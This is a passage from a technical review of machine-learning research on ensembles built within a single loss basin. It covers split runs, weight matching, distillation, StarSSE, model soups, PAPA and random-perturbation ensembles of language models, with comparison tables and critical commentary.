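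A low barrier between two networks therefore doesn't imply a low barrier between the regions around them. It is less clear how far this applies to Bayesian networks in general, because the amount of noise in these experiments came almost entirely from the prior and the training procedure. In two control runs at 16 times the standard width, the typical standard deviation was within 0.1% of what training would have produced without any data. Posteriors shaped more strongly by the data could behave differently.

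## Ensembles built inside one basin

Lion and colleagues tried to build the best ensemble they could from members within a single basin, to find out how much useful diversity one basin contains.

They require the members to be jointly connected. To measure this, they draw random proportions $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_5$ that add up to 1, mix the weights of the five members accordingly, and compare the result with the members' own accuracies:

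$$q = \mathrm{Acc}\Big(\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i\Big)-\sum_i\lambda_i\,\mathrm{Acc}(\theta_i)$$

They average $q$ over 50 draws. A value near zero means that mixing the weights does not reduce accuracy, and a positive value means the mixtures are better than the members. The test is a little lenient for two reasons. All proportions are equally likely, so the largest of the five shares averages about 46% and most mixtures lean towards one member. The average could also obscure a few bad mixtures.

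### Three ensembles with equal budgets

The main comparison uses five-member ensembles of ResNet20 networks. On CIFAR-100, every member of the deep ensemble trains for 190 epochs. Lion and colleagues compared it with two connected ensembles:

- *Split runs*: train one network for 40 epochs, make five copies, and train each for another 150 epochs with its own batch order.
- *Checkpoints of one run*: train one network for 190 epochs while lowering the learning rate to a tenth of its peak, then hold the rate there and save a network every 190 epochs until there are five.

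The split runs rely on what Frankle and colleagues found, that copies of a network stay linearly connected if they share enough of the early training. These runs take slightly less compute than the deep ensemble because the shared 40 epochs run only once. The table gives ensemble accuracy in per cent and joint connectivity in percentage points.

| Ensemble | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Joint connectivity, CIFAR-100 |
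|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 94.43 | 78.15 | 62.85 | −68.2 |
| Split runs | 94.17 | 75.92 | 59.83 | +0.9 |
| Checkpoints of one run | 94.00 | 74.95 | 58.36 | +3.3 |

Staying in one basin lowers ensemble accuracy by less than half a point on CIFAR-10 and by 2 to 4.5 points on the harder datasets. Weaker members can't explain the loss for the split runs. On CIFAR-100, the split networks average 73.5% accuracy individually and the deep ensemble's independent networks 73.4%. Ensembling adds 4.7 points to the independent networks but only 2.4 to the split ones, so the split networks must share more of their mistakes.

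The time of the split controls this trade-off. Copies that separate earlier disagree more but are less connected, and on CIFAR-100 they become jointly connected only if they share about the first 40 epochs. Lion and colleagues think this timing explains why their connected ensembles do better than the results of Fort and colleagues would suggest. Fort and colleagues started their samplers from a finished solution, when a network has already settled most of its predictions, whereas the split runs still have 150 epochs in which to diverge.

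### Reordering the deep ensemble

It seems easier to build a strong connected ensemble by reordering the neurons of a deep ensemble's members until they share a basin. This would keep the deep ensemble's 78.15% accuracy.

Lion and colleagues tried this with weight matching. They began by aligning every member with the first one, then used a joint version that aligns each member with all the others in turn. The table gives joint connectivity in percentage points.

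| Data | Original order | Aligned with the first member | Aligned jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −72 | −26 | −15 |
| CIFAR-100 | −68 | −45 | −41 |
| Tiny ImageNet | −54 | −46 | −45 |

Even with joint matching, mixing the weights loses 41 points on CIFAR-100. Lion and colleagues conclude that permutations can't be used to rediscover an ordinary deep ensemble in one basin, but this experiment can't establish that because the network may be too narrow. Their ResNet20 is four times the standard width, with 64, 128 and 256 channels in its three groups of layers. Ainsworth and colleagues needed 16 to 32 times the standard width to remove the barrier between just two ResNet20s on CIFAR-10.

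They also don't describe a renormalisation step, which the layer normalisation in their networks only partly replaces. Renormalisation would probably have helped, but not enough, since Crisostomi and colleagues' average of five ResNets of the same relative width was far less accurate on CIFAR-100 than a single network even after renormalisation. The result is good evidence that weight matching can't bring five networks of this width into one basin. We can infer little from it about wider networks, or about searches that use the loss to choose all the neuron orders.

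### Learning from other basins

Lion and colleagues then stopped trying to move the deep ensemble's members and tried to imitate them through distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's predictions. The teachers are the independently trained members. Every student starts from the same early checkpoint of the first member, so the students should end up in that member's basin.

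If $f_j$ and $f_\theta$ are the score lists of teacher $j$ and its student, $s$ is the softmax function and $y$ is the correct label, the loss for one image is

$$(1-\beta)\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(s(f_j/\tau),\,s(f_\theta/\tau)\big)-\beta\log\big[s(f_\theta)\big]_y$$

The KL divergence measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and the last term is the ordinary classification loss. Lion and colleagues set $\beta = 0.2$, so the teacher matters more than the labels. With $\beta = 1$, the teacher would have no influence, and the method would reduce to the split runs.

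The temperature $\tau$, which they set to 3, makes the teacher's less likely answers easier to learn from. Suppose a teacher gives three classes the scores 6, 3 and 0. Its probabilities are 95%, 4.7% and 0.2%, and a student would learn little beyond the top label. Dividing the scores by 3 changes the probabilities to 67%, 24% and 9%, which show more clearly that the teacher ranks the second class above the third. Two teachers with the same top label can still give the other classes different probabilities.

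The table compares ensemble accuracies in per cent. The vision transformer (ViT) has six layers and no pretraining. The last column is a control in which Lion and colleagues added the same distillation term to an ordinary deep ensemble.

| Network and data | Deep ensemble | Split runs | Split runs, distilled | Deep ensemble, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 94.43 | 94.17 | 94.46 | 94.45 |
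| ResNet20, CIFAR-100 | 78.15 | 75.92 | 77.56 | 78.42 |
| ResNet20, Tiny ImageNet | 62.85 | 59.83 | 62.61 | 63.29 |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 85.10 | 84.28 | 84.55 | 84.87 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 59.88 | 57.81 | 58.70 | 59.92 |
| ViT, Tiny ImageNet | 44.05 | 39.50 | 42.31 | 44.29 |

The distilled ResNet20s come within 0.6 points of the deep ensemble on every dataset, and mixing their weights lowers their score by at most 1.4 points. They are also about as robust as the deep ensemble on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. The ViTs fall further short, by 1.2 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.7 on Tiny ImageNet.

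A single basin can contain a ResNet20 ensemble that is almost as accurate as a deep ensemble, even at a width where reordering the neurons of the original members fails to bring them into one basin. This doesn't save training compute, because the deep ensemble has to be trained first to provide the teachers. Lion and colleagues conjecture that any basin contains at least part of the knowledge in the others, but that this knowledge is hard to reach without learning from them.

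The control is needed because distillation often improves a student, sometimes beyond its teacher, so the students might have improved for reasons unrelated to other basins. In that case, the deep ensemble should improve too. On CIFAR-100 it gained only 0.3 points, compared with 1.6 for the split runs, and Lion and colleagues take this as evidence that knowledge from the other basins caused most of the improvement.

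The accuracies of the individual members make this less convincing. These are for ResNet20 on CIFAR-100:

| Ensemble | Average member | Ensemble | Gain from ensembling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 73.44 | 78.15 | 4.71 |
| Deep ensemble, distilled | 75.20 | 78.42 | 3.22 |
| Split runs | 73.53 | 75.92 | 2.39 |
| Split runs, distilled | 75.33 | 77.56 | 2.23 |

Distillation improved the members by about 1.8 points in both the deep ensemble and the split runs. In the deep ensemble, a smaller gain from ensembling offset most of this, presumably because the members became more alike. In the split runs, the gain from ensembling barely changed, so the whole improvement came from the better members. The distilled ensemble nearly matches the deep ensemble's accuracy, but its members are individually better and complement each other much less.

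The different teachers may still have mattered, because without them the students might have become more alike, as the members of the deep ensemble did. Distilling from teachers inside the same basin would be a useful further control. If those students did equally well, knowledge from other basins would not be needed to explain the result.

### Fine-tuning inside the pretrained basin

Sadrtdinov and colleagues asked whether better exploration around a single pretrained checkpoint could make up for the advantage of global ensembles, whose members each need separate pretraining.

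They started from snapshot ensembling, fine-tuning the first network normally and then continuing with snapshot cycles. Short cycles with a low peak learning rate produce nearly identical successive networks, while longer cycles with a higher peak take the run out of the basin.

This works well for two networks but less well for five. Each cycle starts where the last one ended, so the run drifts further from the pretrained checkpoint. Training accuracy rises or stays at its maximum while test accuracy falls with every cycle. The networks overfit the new task and gradually lose what they gained from pretraining.

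Sadrtdinov and colleagues' alternative, StarSSE, starts every later cycle from the first fine-tuned network instead of the most recent one, so the networks form a star with the first at its centre. Unlike a local ensemble, StarSSE first uses a single, carefully tuned run to reach a good region. The other runs can then explore that region at a higher learning rate than would be best for fine-tuning from scratch.

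The table compares the best snapshot and StarSSE ensembles of five ResNet-50s with the local and global ones, by accuracy in per cent.

| Pretraining and task | Local | Snapshot | StarSSE | Global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With labels, CIFAR-10 | 97.52 | 97.30 | 97.39 | 97.69 |
| With labels, CIFAR-100 | 85.65 | 86.04 | 86.30 | 86.82 |
| With labels, SUN-397 | 62.23 | 63.63 | 64.20 | 64.65 |
| Self-supervised, CIFAR-10 | 97.97 | 97.94 | 98.06 | 98.14 |
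| Self-supervised, CIFAR-100 | 87.33 | 87.11 | 87.63 | 88.10 |
| Self-supervised, SUN-397 | 65.77 | 65.79 | 66.37 | 67.04 |

On SUN-397 with labelled pretraining, StarSSE closes about four fifths of the gap between local and global ensembles. In most other cases it closes between two fifths and three fifths, but on CIFAR-10 with labelled pretraining it does worse than the local ensemble. StarSSE beats the local ensemble when both are built from CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet. CLIP models learn from pairs of images and captions, and that test had no global ensemble because pretraining several of them would have cost too much.

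The best snapshot and StarSSE ensembles all stayed inside the basin. The next table shows what happened to self-supervised networks on CIFAR-100 when the settings were high enough for them to leave it. Diversity is Fort and colleagues' measure multiplied by 100, but with the larger of the two networks' error rates as the divisor.

| Ensemble | Average member | Diversity | Ensemble accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
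| Local | 86.0 | 66 | 87.3 |
| StarSSE, best settings | 85.8 | 72 | 87.6 |
| StarSSE, long cycles | 83.7 | 82 | 86.2 |
| Snapshot, long cycles | 82.5 | 81 | 85.6 |
| Global | 86.0 | 80 | 88.1 |

Networks from the long cycles are as diverse as those in a global ensemble, but they are 2 to 3 points less accurate, and ensembling doesn't make up for this. Leaving the basin made them diverse, but they lost the knowledge from pretraining. Members of a global ensemble keep it because each starts from its own pretrained checkpoint.

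A further test supports this explanation. Sadrtdinov and colleagues added a penalty that pulled the snapshot run back towards the first fine-tuned network. With long cycles, this raised the average member's accuracy from 82.5% to 85.7% and the ensemble's from 85.6% to 87.3%, about the same as with the best settings. The penalty helped by keeping the run in the basin, so the test doesn't show how a run could leave the basin and improve the ensemble. They leave open whether that is possible. They suspect the problem is that a snapshot run follows only the loss on the new task and gets no information about which directions preserve what the network learned in pretraining.

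Staying too close to the first network is no better. The local method SWAG had a diversity of only 37 on the same task, and its ensemble was 87.0% accurate. The useful members are well away from the first network but still connected to it.

### Shared mistakes

Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025) looked directly at the errors that members of one basin share. In *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, they trained two copies of a network from the same starting weights on different halves of CIFAR-10. The copies were linearly connected, and they formed ensembles from networks on the line between them. They compared these with ensembles whose members were trained from different seeds.

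| Network | Same wrong answer, one basin | Same wrong answer, different seeds | Accuracy, one basin | Accuracy, different seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-22 | 19.7 | 10.5 | 72.2 | 78.2 |
| VGG-11 | 19.6 | 11.2 | 72.9 | 78.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 24.5 | 18.5 | 52.4 | 53.8 |

The convolutional networks from one basin give the same wrong answer almost twice as often. The difference is smaller for the MLPs, perhaps because the two copies' weight vectors were nearly orthogonal even though no barrier separated them.

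This comparison exaggerates how much an ensemble loses by staying in one basin. Each connected ensemble comes from only two training runs, and its members are blends of the same two networks, so they can't differ much. Hepburn and colleagues present such ensembles as a way to reduce training, and the 6-point gap for ResNet-22 is partly a result of that reduction. Lion and colleagues trained each member for as long as the members of the deep ensemble, and found a gap of only 2.2 points on a harder dataset.

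However, connected networks needn't be nearly identical. A preliminary study in *Flat oceans* (2026) split networks from a common training checkpoint and found that their outputs could vary appreciably in regions where both loss and error stayed low.

### Averaging the members' weights

We can often average the weights of ensemble members in one basin and run only the resulting network, which makes up for some of their lost diversity.

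Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, applied this to the networks produced by a hyperparameter search. Practitioners typically fine-tune a pretrained model many times with different settings, such as the learning rate, then keep the best version and discard the rest. A *uniform soup* is the average of all the versions' weights. A *greedy soup* is built by starting with the best version and trying the others in order of accuracy, keeping each only if adding it to the average doesn't lower accuracy on held-out data.

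Selection matters because networks fine-tuned from one checkpoint don't always stay in one basin, and barriers can appear between them at high learning rates. With 72 versions of a CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet, the uniform soup scored 79.97%, slightly below the best single network's 80.38%. The greedy soup kept only five versions and scored 81.03%. An ensemble selected in the same greedy way scored 81.90%, but on five datasets of unusual or altered images, the greedy soup scored higher, with 50.75% against 49.44%.

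For a far larger vision transformer, the greedy soup scored 90.94% on ImageNet and the greedy ensemble scored 90.93%. The gains for text classifiers were smaller. Across four tasks, a soup of BERT models matched the best single model on two and beat it by 0.5 and 0.7 points on the others. Unlike ensembles, soups don't improve calibration.

Wortsman and colleagues derived an approximation for the difference in loss between a soup of two networks and their ensemble:

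$$L_{\text{soup}}-L_{\text{ens}}\approx\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\Big(-\frac{d^2L_{\text{soup}}}{d\alpha^2}+b^2\,\mathbb{E}_x\mathrm{Var}_Y\big[\Delta f_Y(x)\big]\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the position on the line, $b$ is a constant that calibrates the scores, and $\Delta f_Y(x)$ is the difference between the two networks' scores for label $Y$, with $Y$ drawn from the soup's predicted probabilities. If the loss curves upwards between the networks, as it does across a basin, the curvature term is negative and favours the soup. The variance term always favours the ensemble. It grows when the networks' scores differ on labels to which the soup assigns substantial probability, and is small if the networks are similar or the soup is confident. A shared basin is therefore not enough for a soup to match an ensemble. The approximation tracked the measured differences well, except at the highest learning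 rate.

Sadrtdinov and colleagues found that averaging the weights of a local ensemble on CIFAR-100 gave no improvement over a single network, even though no significant barrier separated the members. The average of the best StarSSE networks was about as accurate as the ensemble of the same networks, and clearly better on corrupted images. They attribute this difference to the StarSSE networks surrounding a more convex part of the basin, where the middle is better than the edges.

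Soups depend on a pretrained checkpoint to hold the networks together. PAPA, the method of Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues, does this for networks trained from scratch. The networks start from different random weights and see different data orders and augmentations, but every ten steps each one moves slightly towards the average of the group:

$$\theta_j\leftarrow 0.99\,\theta_j+0.01\,\bar\theta$$

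Without gradients, this pull would halve the differences between the networks in about 690 steps, a little under one epoch at the paper's CIFAR batch size. The gradients keep pushing the networks apart, so they stay different but close enough that their weights can be averaged. The pull weakens in proportion to the learning rate, because otherwise it would overwhelm the smaller gradient steps late in training.

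The table gives test accuracy in per cent, for ten networks on the CIFAR datasets and three on ImageNet.

| Network and data | Best independent network | PAPA, averaged | PAPA, ensemble | Independent ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 96.8 | 97.4 | 97.4 | 97.5 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 82.2 | 84.3 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.8 | 78.4 | 78.4 | 78.7 |

On CIFAR-100, the averaged network recovered almost half of the ensemble's advantage over the best single network, using a tenth of the inference compute. It also beat one network trained for ten times as many epochs, which reached 79.9%, although the two were about equal without data augmentation. Averages of independently trained networks on the CIFAR datasets scored between 1% and 45%, even after activation matching.

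Running all the PAPA networks as an ensemble is almost no better than using the single network made by averaging their weights. Pulling the networks' weights together makes them easy to average, but it also removes most of the disagreement that makes an ensemble useful. After alignment, the features of PAPA networks had cosine similarities of 88% to 99%, compared with 31% to 63% for independent networks. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues therefore recommend an ordinary ensemble if inference compute doesn't matter.

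### Language models and random perturbations

Pretraining several language models independently is so expensive that local ensembles are often the only practical kind. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tested a simple one. They made up to 5,000 copies of a pretrained model, added small random noise to all the weights of each copy, and scored the copies on a small set of examples from the target task. The best 50 then answered new questions by majority vote.

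On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 79.8% to 87.1%. The single best version did much worse than all 50 together. Gan and Isola also found that the versions that most improved on one task tended to do worse on others, and that this specialisation increased with model size. They conclude that large pretrained models are surrounded by a dense "thicket" of different task experts.

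This seems to contradict Fort and colleagues, who found little useful diversity in random directions around an image classifier. But the language-model ensembles also select their members using examples from the task, and many of the gains come from correcting the format of answers. In Gan and Isola's breakdown of an ensemble's 86.7% accuracy on GSM8K, 19.0 points came from questions that the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 points came from questions it had got wrong.

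Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, showed that the gains don't require changing the weights. They left the model frozen and gave each ensemble member a fixed random preference for some tokens over others by adding noise to the final scores. Selection and voting stayed the same. They also sampled 50 answers from the original model and took a vote without selection. The table gives accuracies in per cent for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle, and MATH-500 and OlympiadBench contain harder mathematics problems.

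| Task | Original model | Noisy weights, averaged | Noisy weights, vote | Noisy scores, vote | Repeated sampling, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 68.4 | 91.7 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | 87.6 | 89.8 | 91.9 | 89.4 |
| MATH-500 | 63.3 | 62.0 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 77.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 38.0 | 36.5 | 48.3 | 52.5 | 49.8 |

Adding noise to the scores works about as well as adding noise to the weights, and uses a fifth as many candidates. Repeated sampling works nearly as well for this model, but selection mattered more for weaker models. Dufour and colleagues don't rule out that useful experts exist near the pretrained weights, but the ensemble's accuracy is no longer good evidence that they do.

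Averaging the noisy weights gives almost no benefit, as we'd expect. The average of 50 independent random perturbations is about $\sqrt{50}\approx 7$ times smaller than a single perturbation, so the averaged model is nearly the original. Soups work because fine-tuning moves the networks in directions that improve the task. These perturbations share no such direction, so all the benefit comes from the vote.

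The shape of the noise still matters. *Modular Norm RandOpt* (Yoshihara and Hamade, 2026) scaled the noise separately for each part of the model, according to that part's role and how sensitive its layer is to changes. With 100 candidates and 25 voters, this raised the GSM8K accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from 68.4% to 74.2%. With only 25 candidates, it beat the original method with 300.

Better individual members explain only a small part of this reduction. The share of high-scoring candidates rose enough to justify using 1.2 to 1.8 times fewer candidates, not 12 times fewer. Yoshihara and Hamade attribute most of the improvement to how the correct votes were distributed over the questions. An extra correct vote can change the ensemble's answer if the right answer is narrowly losing, but it has no effect if the ensemble is already correct. Two local ensembles with equally accurate members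 can therefore differ considerably in accuracy.

The evidence for global ensembles of language models comes from pretraining. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) studied how to make the best use of a fixed amount of text when computation is plentiful. It extrapolated the loss of ever larger single models and of ever larger ensembles of independently trained models, and the estimated limit was clearly lower for the ensembles. Distilling an ensemble into a single model an eighth of its size kept 83% of the improvement. Like Lion and colleagues' students, the distilled model needs the independent networks only during training.
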